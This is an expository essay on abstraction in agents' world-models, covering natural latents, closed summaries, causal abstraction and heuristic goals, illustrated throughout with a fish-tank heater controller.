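The earlier forecast assumed that the water as a whole loses 5% of its excess at each step. In a real tank, much of the heat leaves through the surface. Suppose the top half of the tank loses 10% of its excess at each step and the bottom half loses none. While the pump runs, both halves are at nearly the same temperature, so the average still loses about 5%. The small differences between cells change the next average by only about 0.005°C, so closure holds for practical purposes.

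When the pump stops, the warm water settles on top. Suppose the two layers then exchange no heat. Three tanks with the same average temperature now have different futures:

| Top half | Bottom half | Average now | Average after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.6°C | 23.6°C | 23.6°C | 23.42°C |
| 25.6°C | 21.6°C | 23.6°C | 23.32°C |
| 27.2°C | 20.0°C | 23.6°C | 23.24°C |

*The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) treats closure as a matter of degree. It measures the failure of closure by comparing the result of letting the detailed system develop and then summarising it with the result of summarising it first and then letting the summary develop. For the layers at 25.6°C and 21.6°C, the first order gives 23.32°C and the second gives 23.42°C, so the closure error is 0.10°C. It grows to about 0.4°C after ten steps. Whether that matters depends on how far ahead the controller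 needs to predict and how much error the fish can tolerate. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* similarly found that the variables needed for accurate prediction depend on the observation window and the tolerance, among other things.

The correction step fails as well. If the sensor is near the surface, it reads 25.6°C, and repeated corrections will pull the controller's estimate towards that figure. The tank rule would then leave the heater off while the bottom half of the tank was at 21.6°C, and more readings from the same place wouldn't help.

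The controller could instead track two temperatures, one for each layer. These are closed as long as each layer stays uniform and the layers stay separate. Two numbers are still far fewer than a hundred, but the controller would need a sensor in each layer or some other information about the lower one.

### Symmetry and the cost of tracking

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, offers an explanation of why closed summaries exist. Suppose one can rearrange a system's parts without changing the probabilities that govern it:

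$$p(g \cdot x_{t+1} \mid g \cdot x_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$$

where $g$ is the rearrangement. A summary that records only what all these rearrangements leave unchanged is then closed. Such symmetry is sufficient but not necessary.

In an idealised tank where mixing makes all the cells interchangeable, this summary is the list of a hundred temperatures, with no record of which cell has which. Reducing the list to its average requires the further fact that each cell loses heat in proportion to its excess. When the pump stops, cells in the same layer are still interchangeable, but a cell near the surface is no longer interchangeable with one near the bottom. With less symmetry, the summary must keep more detail. Rosas proves more generally that a smaller set of symmetries gives a closed summary that is at least as detailed.

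His main example is the Ehrenfest model, a simple model of gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, at most one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber. If $z$ of the $n$ molecules are in the first chamber and $q$ is the chance that the chosen molecule moves, the number in that chamber falls by one with probability

$$\frac{q\,z}{n}$$

and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. Neither depends on which molecules are where, so the count is closed.

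Suppose an observer gets a noisy report of every molecule's position at each step. To track the detailed state, the observer must assign a probability to each of $2^n$ arrangements. Rosas calculates that a supercomputer performing $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about fourteen days for a single update with 40 molecules, and around forty thousand years with 50. Tracking the count takes only $n + 1$ probabilities, which the same computer could update in a few quadrillionths of a second. The difference is smaller for the tank, because normal distributions are easy to store. A full model of the cells takes 100 estimates and 5,050 variances and covariances, while the summary takes one estimate and one variance.

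An observer who adds up the noisy reports can no longer combine several reports about the same molecule, so the estimate of the count is less accurate than the best possible one. Rosas presents this simpler estimate as a less informative but more tractable alternative. The theory guarantees that the observer can update it from its last value and the new total, but not that it uses all the available information.

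Rosas also tested closed summaries in Hopfield networks, a simple kind of neural network that stores patterns and settles into whichever one best matches its starting state. He stored every rotation and reflection of the letters G, J and R in networks of 400 neurons, and checked how well each summary of the network's state predicted its own value 250 steps later. Summaries that respected the symmetries, such as one that kept the letter's identity but ignored its orientation, did substantially better than random groupings of the same size. But random groupings are a weak baseline, and Rosas already knew the symmetries because he had built them in. He considers finding closed summaries efficiently in an unfamiliar system to be a key remaining challenge.

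### A world-model with several levels

*Value Formation* describes a multi-level world-model, with nodes for both atoms and spiders, that lets an agent track each thing at a convenient level. The tank's controller can predict the temperature of the water as a whole, where the model is closed, and derive estimates for the cells from that prediction. If the forecast for the water is 23.4 ± 0.34°C, the forecast for any one cell is 23.4 ± 1.05°C. A reading from one cell then corrects the estimate for the water as a whole, which in turn corrects the estimates for the other cells.

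Several levels can be closed at once. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker who wanders between the nodes of a network with five communities, two of ten nodes and three of twenty. The walker usually stays within a community and occasionally crosses to another. The chance of being in each community next depends only on the present community, not on the exact node. The chance of being in a small or a large community next depends only on the size of the present one. An agent that cares only about community size can therefore ignore everything else.

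These levels are tidy because the network is regular. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis expected real hierarchies to stack unevenly. Earth has cells, organisms, populations and societies, while Mars has fewer layers. So the world has no single "third level", and an agent can't reach the right level just by adjusting one error tolerance that applies everywhere. In the tank, the water may need only one level above the cells of water, while a fish might need levels for its organs, its body and its shoal.

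The same detailed system can also belong to several high-level ones. Ruthenis's example is a person who works for a company and takes part in a political movement. The company and the movement may hardly affect each other, so an agent can track the company without a model of the movement. The agent also needs only coarse information about the tracked object's surroundings. Someone who models Earth can use high-level summaries of the rest of the universe, just as the tank's controller represents a whole room with one number.

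### The glider

All the clusters tracked so far have had fixed members. The hundred cells of the tank are the same hundred cells at every step. But a fish swims from cell to cell, so a rule that tracks the fish can't use the same cells each time.

Conway's Game of Life contains a clear case. The game runs on an infinite grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. As Carlini explains in *Improved Logic Gates on Conway's Game of Life*, a live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

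A glider is a pattern of five live cells that fits in a square of nine. It cycles through four shapes, returning to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Ruthenis gives three steps for each cell of movement, but the correct number is four. After twelve steps, the glider occupies a completely different set of nine cells, yet anyone watching would call it the same glider. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses gliders as a simple stand-in for objects in physics. It claims the same method would apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

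In empty space, a glider's position, direction and current shape determine its entire future, so a summary made up of these three is perfectly closed. After 1,000 steps, the glider will have moved exactly 250 cells diagonally. If another pattern gets in its way, this prediction fails, and the agent needs a model of both patterns.

The problem is specifying what the summary summarizes. A natural latent requires a fixed set of parts, such as the left and right halves of the tank, but the glider doesn't occupy fixed cells. Ruthenis sets out this problem in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025), calling the glider a "virtual object" that drifts across the cells. Ruthenis had tried to define it as a synergistic variable over the whole grid, which was instructive but soon became clunky. Sets of cells might serve as the parts instead, but it isn't clear how to choose the sets.

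An agent that already knows about gliders can use the predict-and-correct cycle to work out which cells to observe. If it last saw a glider 40 steps ago, it should look ten cells further along the diagonal, and what it observes there will confirm or correct its prediction. So an object's movement alone is probably not a serious obstacle to tracking it. It is harder to explain how the agent learned that there were gliders to track.

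### Shifting structures

Ruthenis saw the glider as one case of a general problem. A high-level object places few constraints on its low-level parts. Logic gates, streams of water, or even star systems that exchange asteroids can form a device that adds two numbers. An agent that knows only that something adds numbers knows almost nothing about its parts. The same low-level nodes may also form one object now and another later. Most methods for learning structure assume that the structure stays fixed and that the learner gets many samples of it. Here the structure changes from sample to sample, so the learner may see each version only once.

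Ruthenis's answer uses knowledge of which objects tend to occur together. Suppose an agent had a probability distribution over every set of objects that a simple, orderly universe might contain, with simpler sets more probable. If the agent learned that it was looking at a dog, it would strongly expect a head, four legs and a tail. It would give some probability to three legs and almost none to twenty heads. It would also expect dog cells at a lower level, perhaps an owner nearby, and something like Earth's evolutionary history in the background. With these expectations, the agent would no longer have to work out the structure with certainty from the nodes it observes.

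Computing the full distribution would take a hypothetical "hypercomputer", so Ruthenis looked for a practical substitute, which he called "truesight". He modelled it on the convolutional neural network, a kind of image classifier that applies the same feature detectors at every position in a picture. Such a network can recognise a dog even if the picture is shifted slightly to the left. Ruthenis wanted to extend this to many other transformations. The agent would try different ways of re-describing new data, starting with the most probable, until it found a familiar object. For a glider, the transformation is a change of position, so a detector that moved across the grid would find it.

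This approach has to restrict which transformations are allowed, because some transformation will turn almost anything into anything else. Otherwise, an agent could re-describe a brick as a dog. Ruthenis replies that only a few transformations are probable in a simple, orderly universe. That seems reasonable, but the proposal depends heavily on a probability distribution over transformations that nobody has specified.

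A commenter thought Ruthenis relied too much on explicit search and suggested starting with the cells that change. If a single glider crosses an otherwise empty grid for 1,000 steps, the cells that change form its trail. Other natural steps might then narrow the trail down to the glider or separate several objects. The commenter added that people may search for a transformation only when something goes wrong, and otherwise deduce the right one in stages.

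This works well in the commenter's example. The trail is a diagonal band four cells wide and contains about 1,000 cells, a tiny part of an infinite grid, and the glider at any moment is the five live cells in it. But the method needs a background where little else changes. If two gliders cross, their trails overlap. In the tank, every cell's temperature changes at every step, so the method selects all of them. Objects that don't change would never appear in the set of changed cells. One example in the Game of Life is a square of four live cells, which stays the same because each cell has three live neighbours.

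Another commenter proposed variables that control how other variables are related, with further variables that control those relationships, and so on. The glider's position could be a variable of this kind, since it determines which cells currently move together. This is a neat way to represent a moving object in a causal graph, but an agent would still need to discover the variable.

The two main proposals leave a circular problem. Truesight finds new instances of familiar objects, so the agent must have learned those objects already. The procedure for learning objects, which builds the hierarchy of abstractions, needs samples in which the structure stays fixed. The agent can't assemble those samples until it can recognise the same object in different places. Ruthenis states this problem in the third post in the series and suggests that the agent must learn both abilities together, along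 with a way of assembling suitable samples, but called the post little more than a stub. Looking for cells that change might give the agent a starting point in a quiet environment, but neither proposal explains how it would pick out its first object in a busy one.

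## Detecting and correcting an undesirable state

Ruthenis writes that a heuristic corrects "undesirable" states, with the quotation marks in the original. In this model, a state is undesirable only in the sense that it makes a heuristic's condition $c$ fail. The agent need not dislike cold water or know that it harms fish. If a learning process produced the tank rule, its threshold is 23.5°C because heating colder water was correlated with reward in the past. Learning with a tank that had always held goldfish might have produced a rule that treats 25°C as undesirable.

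The condition returns only 0 or 1, so water at 23.4°C is exactly as undesirable as water at 5°C. *Value Formation* uses a graded form instead. It describes a heuristic's goal as a pair, a node in the world-model and a target value for that node. Each heuristic also has an activation strength, which measures how strongly it pushes for its own action. Ruthenis assumes that this strength increases as the node moves away from its target. One simple choice is

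$$s = k\,|x - x^*|$$

where $x$ is the node's value, $x^*$ is the target and $k$ is a constant. If the water's target is 25°C and $k = 2$, the strength is 3 at 23.5°C and 40 at 5°C.

The graded form also fixes the earlier problem of heating the water for ten hours. Water at 40°C satisfies a rule that requires at least 23.5°C, but it is 15°C from the target and gives a strength of 30. A search for a lower strength would therefore stop heating at 25°C. The graded form adds less when a node has only two values, such as "fork" and "no fork" in chess, because the node is then either at its target or not.

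Ruthenis presents the pair as the best summary another part of the agent could give of what the heuristic does, so the pair needn't exist inside the heuristic. That other part could observe when the heuristic acts, or run it on simulated states of the world-model and record its responses. In the tank example, it might find that the heater comes on at every simulated temperature below 25°C and infer that the target is 25°C, even if no circuit stores that number.

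### Conflicts between heuristics

Two heuristics can call for opposite actions. Ruthenis's first essay settles such conflicts by weight, so a heuristic that has earned more credit in the past wins more often. *Value Formation* uses activation strength, which depends on the present state. Each heuristic sends its strength over a shared channel, and the agent's action is some function of all the strengths and the actions the heuristics call for. The strengths needn't share a scale. In Ruthenis's example, one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, so the first always loses to the second, however far its node is from the target.

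The function makes a large difference. Suppose the tank also has a cooler, and a second heuristic has a target of 21°C because cool water used to keep algae down. Its $k$ is 1, while the first heuristic's is 2. If the stronger heuristic controls the equipment at each moment, the water settles where the two strengths are equal:

$$2\,(25 - T) = T - 21, \qquad T \approx 23.7$$

Ruthenis also considers a planner that tries to minimize the sum of all the strengths. Between 21°C and 25°C, each degree of warming reduces the first strength by 2 and increases the second by 1, so the planner heats the water to 25°C.

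So the same two heuristics can produce either temperature. An observer who saw the water stay at 23.7°C might infer that this was the target, although neither heuristic has that target. Ruthenis admitted finding no general and compact account of how conflicts are resolved, partly because the outcome depends on whether the agent can achieve both goals to some degree or must choose between them. In the extreme case, two goals are directly opposed and one is always stronger, so it suppresses the other completely, as with a desire to smoke and a desire to stay healthy.

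### Changing a summary

A heuristic that wins the contest still can't set the water's temperature directly, because its only action node is the heater. The temperature is a summary of the nodes beneath it, so the heuristic has to change it by changing those nodes, and there are many ways to do that.

Suppose the water is at 23°C and the goal is to raise the average by 0.5°C. Someone could warm all hundred cells by 0.5°C, or replace one litre of the water with a litre at 73°C, which warms a single cell by 50°C. Both methods add about 209 kilojoules, as much as the heater delivers in 17 minutes at full power, and both bring the average to 23.5°C.

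If mixing halves every cell's difference from the average at each step, the two tanks soon look alike. The hot cell starts 49.5°C above the new average. After six steps it is only 0.8°C above, which is within the normal noise, but a fish in that cell would already be dead.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if setting a variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

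| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The overall risk of heart disease is about 48%. If a doctor brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk could be 10% or 80%, depending on whether the treatment changes HDL or LDL.

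Their figures also show that a total can be useful for predicting disease but not for predicting the effect of changing that total. Among people who already have a medium total, about 61% have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL. So 61% is a sound estimate for a patient whose chart says "medium". But neither way of giving a patient a medium total produces a risk of 61%.

Spirtes and Scheines warn that a randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. A trial of one drug gives one estimate of how total cholesterol affects heart disease, and its results don't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would give a very different estimate. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, describe a real case in which some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others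 found an increase.

Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on the effect in question. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 30% for either kind of medium total. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but not on another disease that affects 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong similarly proposes that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest is too. In the tank, "raise the average by 0.5°C" has a fairly definite effect on tomorrow's water temperature but not on the fish today.

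The second cholesterol example works only because two risks happen to be exactly equal. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a standard assumption of causal inference excludes such coincidences, so they have to modify the assumption. The tank example is more robust because there is a physical reason why different ways of heating the water have the same later effect.

### Causal abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the idea of a consistent summary into a definition. Suppose $X$ is a detailed model, $Y$ is a high-level model, and $\tau$ calculates the high-level state from the detailed one. A second function, $\omega$, translates each detailed intervention $i$ into a high-level one. The high-level model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every intervention in a chosen set,

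$$\tau\big(P(X \mid do(i))\big) = P\big(Y \mid do(\omega(i))\big)$$

The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then summarising, and the right side is the result of summarising first and then intervening in the high-level model. The two must give the same probabilities. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) describes this as a typical requirement for causal abstractions. It is stricter than closure, at least in the plain predictive sense, because the summary must also give the right answer when someone intervenes in the system.

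The translation must also ensure that if one detailed intervention is part of another, the high-level version of the first is part of the high-level version of the second. Without this rule, leaving the detailed system alone could correspond to intervening on the high-level one.

We can test the average temperature with a theorem by Rubenstein and colleagues about linear systems in which one group of variables determines another. If every variable in the first group has the same total influence on the second, the averages of the two groups form an exact high-level model. Here, the first group is the cells' present temperatures and the second is their temperatures at the next step.

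Suppose every cell loses 5% of its excess over the room at each step, whether that heat goes directly or by way of other cells. Each cell then passes on 95% of any extra heat:

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 = 47.5, \qquad 1 \times 50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$$

Divided among a hundred cells, both methods add 0.475°C to the next average, which is what the one-number model predicts. So the average passes the test as long as the high-level model contains nothing else. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the factor that links the two averages as $a/m$, where $a$ is the total influence of each variable and $m$ is the size of the second group. That leaves out $n$, the size of the first group. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the correct factor, $an/m$, which is 0.95 for the tank.)

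This result depends on equal heat loss, not on mixing, but mixing matters when losses differ. Suppose, as before, that the top half loses 10% of its excess at each step and the bottom half loses none. Heating one cell by 50°C then adds 0.45°C to the next average if the cell is at the top and 0.50°C if it is at the bottom. Without mixing, these contributions would be about 0.17°C and 0.50°C after ten steps. If the water mixed completely after the first step, they would be about 0.28°C and 0.32°C, so the method of heating would make little difference.

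The test fails once the high-level model also includes the health of the fish. The one-number model predicts the same outcome for both methods, while the detailed model predicts that a fish in cell 17 survives only one of them. The water mixes too late to prevent this difference. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a theorem for certain linear systems after they have settled, and suggest reading such models as describing processes that settle quickly compared with their surroundings. This reading may justify treating the water as having one temperature, but it doesn't cover what happens to a fish before the water settles.

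### Which interventions are possible

The definition applies only to a chosen set of interventions, so it is too easy to satisfy when that set is small enough. In Beckers and Halpern's example, two completely unrelated models are exact transformations of each other because the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one possible state.

"Abstracting Causal Models" proposes a series of increasingly strict definitions. In a "τ-abstraction", the function that summarises states also determines how interventions translate, so nobody can choose a convenient translation separately. A "strong" abstraction must support every intervention on the high-level variables. In a "constructive" abstraction, each high-level variable also summarises its own separate cluster of detailed variables. This is close to Ruthenis's description of an object as a cluster with a summary.

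A voting example shows why the permitted interventions matter. A campaign can run either of two advertisements to 99 voters in three groups, and each advertisement affects everyone in a group the same way. A high-level model that records only each group's total can predict the effect of each advertisement. But it has no clear counterpart for an intervention that makes voter 3 vote yes, because fixing one vote doesn't determine the group's total.

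The tank's controller is in much the same position as the campaign. Its action nodes limit it to one heater, which always warms the same cells first, so raising the average leaves little ambiguity, even about what happens to the fish. If the owner adds a valve that releases nearly boiling water, the controller has a second way to raise the average, and the average no longer determines what happens to the fish. A condition that was safe with the heater alone can become dangerous when the agent gains new actions, particularly if the action rule $g$ is a search, which would accept any method that satisfies the condition.

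*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) addresses summaries that violate the "abstract invariance condition". Most definitions of abstraction require this condition, which allows two detailed states to share a summary only if they have the same effects on the rest of the high-level model. Xia and Bareinboim note that the condition is hard to verify in practice and often violated. Instead of requiring it, they treat a high-level intervention as a probability distribution over the detailed interventions it might stand for.

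Their example has two insurance companies and two cheap plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one plan and 10% under the other. When the first company sells a cheap plan, it sells the good one 80% of the time, while the second company does so 20% of the time. If both companies keep to these habits, a customer with a cheap plan has a 74% chance of a successful claim with the first company and a 26% chance with the second. The term "cheap plan" therefore has a usable meaning only while these habits last.

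*Approximate Causal Abstractions* extends Beckers and Halpern's account to high-level models that are only roughly right. A commenter on a review of their paper explained that one can measure the error by averaging over the detailed interventions that are likely to occur. By this measure, the temperature of a room is a good summary, even though it would be misleading if someone froze one half and burned the other. This seems a sensible standard for a scientist who knows how people usually heat rooms. It is less reassuring for an agent that searches for plans, because the search determines which interventions are likely. If hot water from the valve happens to be the quickest way to raise the average temperature, the agent will usually choose it, even if people rarely heat rooms that way.

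There is also some disagreement about whether causal abstraction is the right test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that existing definitions may not preserve a model's ability to predict the effects of interventions correctly, and that one must first say which actions count as which interventions. In the tank, someone has to decide whether switching on the heater counts as an intervention on the average, on the nearest cells or only on the heater. Other actions don't set a variable. Insulating the tank, for example, changes how fast it cools. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to arbitrary changes to a system's mechanisms, such as this one.

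### Are natural latents good for acting on?

Unlike causal abstraction, natural latents are defined without reference to interventions. Wentworth and Lorell begin with two agents who agree on the probabilities of what they observe, and neither of the conditions for a natural latent, mediation and redundancy, involves $do(...)$. A variable can therefore be a very good natural latent and still be ambiguous as a target for action. This is an inference from the two definitions, not a result that Wentworth and Lorell state.

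For example, suppose one timer controls the tank's lamp and heater, so that the water is bright and warm by day and dark and cool by night. "Day" is a natural latent between brightness and temperature, since it can be inferred from either one and nothing else connects them. Suppose an agent with its own torch and small heater has a heuristic whose target is "day". It could make the water bright but leave it cold, which would suit the plants, or make it warm but leave it dark, which would suit the fish. The ambiguity would disappear if the agent could set the timer, since the timer controls both brightness and temperature.

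The two ideas do meet in one case. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the complete states of a system at an earlier and a later time, and a function $\Lambda$ of the earlier state is an exact natural latent between them. Because $X_1$ is complete, no hidden variable influences both states. Putting the system into a state $x$ therefore has the same later effects as finding it there, and mediation gives

$$P(X_2 \mid do(X_1 = x)) = P(X_2 \mid X_1 = x) = P(X_2 \mid \Lambda(x))$$

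So any two ways of producing the same $\Lambda$ have the same effects on $X_2$. This fits the isolated gas, where collisions soon scramble everything except the energy. After a while, only the total energy someone adds should matter, not which molecules they speed up.

This argument covers only states that the agent's probability distribution already includes. In the approximate version, the mediation error is an average, so a state that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to it. A cell that is 50°C hotter than the rest is 50 standard deviations from normal, and the summary could fail completely in that state without noticeably changing its measured error. This limitation is serious because actions can easily produce states that would never have occurred otherwise.

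There doesn't seem to be a published theorem showing when a natural latent is also a causal abstraction. The closest link is Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. Wentworth accepts the two-route condition as the basic idea but doesn't connect it to natural latents. He mainly disputes a conjecture that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is also constructive.

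Wentworth's first counterexample was a fluid, treated as a summary of its particles. The density at one place depends on different particles at different times, so no fixed division of the particles into clusters works. He later found that this example didn't satisfy the definition of a τ-abstraction, and concluded that the definition covers considerably fewer cases than he had thought. He offered a second counterexample, in which the detailed model shuffles some of its variables at random and the high-level model puts them back in order. He was fairly confident of it but asked readers to look for mistakes. In both examples, parts change roles, which also made the glider hard to define as an object.

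People may choose causal summaries partly according to what they need to decide. Kinney and Lombrozo's *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* reports five studies with 1,964 participants, whose preferences fitted a theory that people favour a simpler causal description unless it leaves out information that matters for their decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, so "red" is enough to predict and control its behaviour and "scarlet" adds nothing, but the distinction matters for a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet. These results suggest that a summary has to be useful for the decision at hand, but they don't show that people's causal summaries are natural latents, which don't depend on anyone's decisions in this way.

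### When the object breaks up

So far, the tank's water has remained a single object. Suppose the pump stops when all the water is at 24°C. A cold floor then cools the bottom half of the tank while a lamp warms the top half at the same rate. Later, the top is at 29°C and the bottom is at 19°C. The average is still 24°C, so the tank rule, which requires at least 23.5°C, does nothing.

Even if this controller measured the temperature of every cell exactly, $c$ would still return 1, so the problem is not a badly placed sensor, as it was with the earlier controller. The graded form has the same weakness. With a target of 25°C and $k = 2$, the heuristic's strength is 2 both before and after the water separates.

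Without the lamp, the rule does act, but it makes part of the tank worse. The average falls below 23.5°C once the bottom half has cooled below 23°C. If the heater is near the surface, it warms the top half until the average returns to 23.5°C. By the time the bottom reaches 19°C, the top is at 28°C. The rule has kept the average at 23.5°C, but neither layer is at a good temperature for the fish.

A condition that checked each cell separately would detect the change. The average squared distance of the layers from 25°C, ignoring the noise in the cells, is

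$$\frac{(29 - 25)^2 + (19 - 25)^2}{2} = 26$$

compared with 1 when all the water was at 24°C. The difference of 25 is the variance between the layers, which the average discards. But a rule like this gives up the main advantage of a summary, because it needs to know about every part of the tank.

*Value Formation* describes a process that could cause this problem. If two heuristics together keep some further node within a narrow range, the agent may infer that this node was their purpose, combine them into a single goal, and stop caring about the original targets. In Ruthenis's example, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he values status, and would now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

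Suppose the tank's agent once had separate heuristics for the top and bottom halves, each with a target of 25°C and $k = 2$, and combined them into one goal for the average temperature. Ruthenis expects the combined goal to be roughly as strong as the original two together. When the whole tank is at 24°C, its strength is 2 + 2 = 4. After the water separates, the original heuristics would have strengths of 8 and 12, but the combined goal would still be at 4. Combining them made sense while the pump ran, because the two temperatures were always nearly equal.

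Ruthenis also considers what happens when an agent learns that something it cares about isn't what it thought. In an "ontology expansion", the agent learns that the thing has parts. It can keep caring about the whole and ignore the parts, as someone can care whether a friend is happy without caring how the bacteria in the friend's gut are arranged. In an "ontology break", the agent learns that the thing doesn't exist. It can then "decompile" the goal, which means returning to the earlier goals that led to it and recombining them differently. For example, someone who loses their faith might realise that they had wanted a community and look for one elsewhere.

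According to Ruthenis, most real cases lie between these extremes. The stopped pump seems to be one of them, since the water still exists but "the temperature of the water" no longer describes it well. In Ruthenis's examples, an agent discovers a mistake in its world-model, but here the world-model was right until the world changed. Decompiling would still help, because separate targets for the two layers would work again. But the agent has to keep some record of the old goals, which a simple controller wouldn't have, and something has to prompt it to look.

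Redundancy could provide the prompt. While the pump runs, any large part of the tank gives roughly the same temperature as any other, so a large disagreement is a sign that the water is no longer one object. Suppose two of the controller's four sensor cells are near the surface and two are near the bottom. Noise normally makes the averages of the two pairs differ by about 1°C, so a difference of 10°C would be unmistakable. Ruthenis's model doesn't include this check, but a second heuristic could perform it. That heuristic would have nothing to correct and earn no reward while the pump works, so an agent that learns only from reward might never acquire it.

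## Why heuristics would be defined over natural abstractions

The claim that heuristics track objects such as the tank's water is an intuition of Ruthenis's, not part of the definition of a heuristic. But Ruthenis's essays and Wentworth's work contain most of the steps of an argument for it:

1. Selection keeps rules that connect actions to reward.
2. The further the reward is from the action, the more nodes the best action depends on.
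3. In a world that abstracts well, most of these influences cancel, so a few summaries are enough.
4. A learner with limited memory and data finds those summaries.
5. Its rules therefore come to be defined over them.

The growth in the number of relevant nodes is close to a mathematical fact, the cancellation is an empirical observation, and the final step has the least support.

### Learning which rules earn reward

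An agent in Ruthenis's model starts out knowing nothing about its environment, and at first its rules can only connect observation nodes to action nodes. It tries a few rules at random and keeps the ones that are followed by high reward. This requires some way of working out which past actions contributed to a reward. Ruthenis didn't propose one and instead asked what any solution would imply.

A rule can keep earning reward only if its actions affect the reward and the observations that trigger it carry some information about which action is best. In the tank, the heater affects the fish, and the sensor cells are informative because the water's temperature affects both them and the fish. So a learner that keeps successful rules also picks up some of the environment's causal structure, even if it never stores an explicit model.

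Over a short trial, a useless rule can also succeed by luck. Suppose the controller tests 100 rules for ten days each. If none of the rules affects the fish, and the fish do better than usual on half of all days, there is about a 66% chance that at least one rule has nine or more good days. With 100 days per rule, luck would almost never produce such a high proportion of good days. Given enough time, selection therefore favours rules with a real connection to reward. But that alone doesn't favour summaries, because a rule that depends only on cell 17 also has a real connection to reward.

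### The widening cone

Ruthenis considers an environment with one action node $a$ and one reward node $r$, in which the agent does best if $r$ always has the value $n$. If $a$ and $r$ are the same node, the best action is simply $do(a = n)$. If $a$ is a parent of $r$, the action takes one step to have an effect:

$$r^{t+1} = f_r(r^t,\; a^t,\; P_r^t)$$

Here $P_r$ is the set of $r$'s other parents. To choose $a$, the agent needs the present values of $r$ and of those parents. With one node $x_1$ between $a$ and $r$, the effect takes two steps:

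$$x_1^{t+1} = f_1(x_1^t,\; a^t,\; P_1^t)$$

$$r^{t+2} = f_r(r^{t+1},\; x_1^{t+1},\; P_r^{t+1})$$

The agent now needs the present values of $x_1$ and its other parents, and also the next values of $r$ and its other parents, which depend on nodes further back. Ruthenis calls this spreading set of nodes a "causality cone". To see how fast it can grow, suppose every node has three parents and no two nodes share one:

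| Links from $a$ to $r$ | What the best action depends on | Present values needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r$ and its other parents now | 3 |
| 2 | $x_1$ and its other parents now, $r$ and its other parents one step later | 12 |
| 3 | $x_1$ and its other parents now, $x_2$ and its other parents one step later, $r$ and its other parents two steps later | 39 |

With ten links, the number is about 89,000. Real cones usually grow more slowly because neighbouring nodes share parents. In the tank, the cone soon covers all the water, so it can't grow much further.

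The argument also concerns the best possible action, and an agent can often do well without finding it. An ordinary thermostat in a fish tank heats the water a little, checks the temperature and adjusts, without predicting anything. This works because the water responds within minutes. If the only feedback were the health of the fish a month later, the thermostat would have much more need to predict what happens in between.

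### When the influences cancel

Ruthenis said only that cancellation "might be ubiquitous" in an environment that abstracts well. In slides on the hypothesis, Wentworth presents it as an empirical finding that people can divide the world into chunks whose long-distance effects have short summaries, and adds that something like this must often be true for science to work. The success of science is good evidence that such chunks exist, but it comes from questions scientists have managed to answer, so it may lead us to overestimate how much of the world abstracts well.

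Suppose the best heater setting for the tank depends on a weighted average of all hundred cells, with weights that vary by about 10% because the fish spend more time in some cells than in others. Using the plain average instead changes the result by only about 0.01°C, because the independent noise in the cells mostly cancels. But if an automatic feeder opens only when someone enters a ten-digit code, knowing the average of the digits doesn't help, because every digit matters.

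No theorem guarantees that cancellation is common. The telephone theorem shows that only conserved information survives over a long enough distance, but that could still be a lot of information. Wentworth used to assume, from experience with physics, that conserved information would have few dimensions in practice, but later conceded that this is arguably false in general.

### Limited memory and limited data

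Ruthenis's *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, which describes itself as highly speculative, argues that agents abstract mainly because their memory is limited. Predicting human society from its particles would take a computer larger than the Earth. An agent with limited memory therefore builds new concepts out of simpler ones and, for each new concept, stores only the properties that matter from outside, discarding its internal detail.

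Limited data has a similar effect. Suppose a controller can read all hundred cells and uses 200 noisy examples to learn how much heat is best. If it fits a separate weight to every cell, errors in the weights add about as much variance to its predictions as the noise does. If it fits one weight to the average of the cells, error in that weight adds about 0.5% of the noise variance. A single weight on cell 17 would be just as easy to learn, but cell 17 is a much poorer guide to the tank's temperature.

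This gives the water's temperature another advantage over cell 17's. But the comparison assumes that the learner already has the average among its candidates. It doesn't show how a learner would find the average among all possible combinations of cells.

### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Attempts to prove that a good controller needs a model of what it controls go back to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates.

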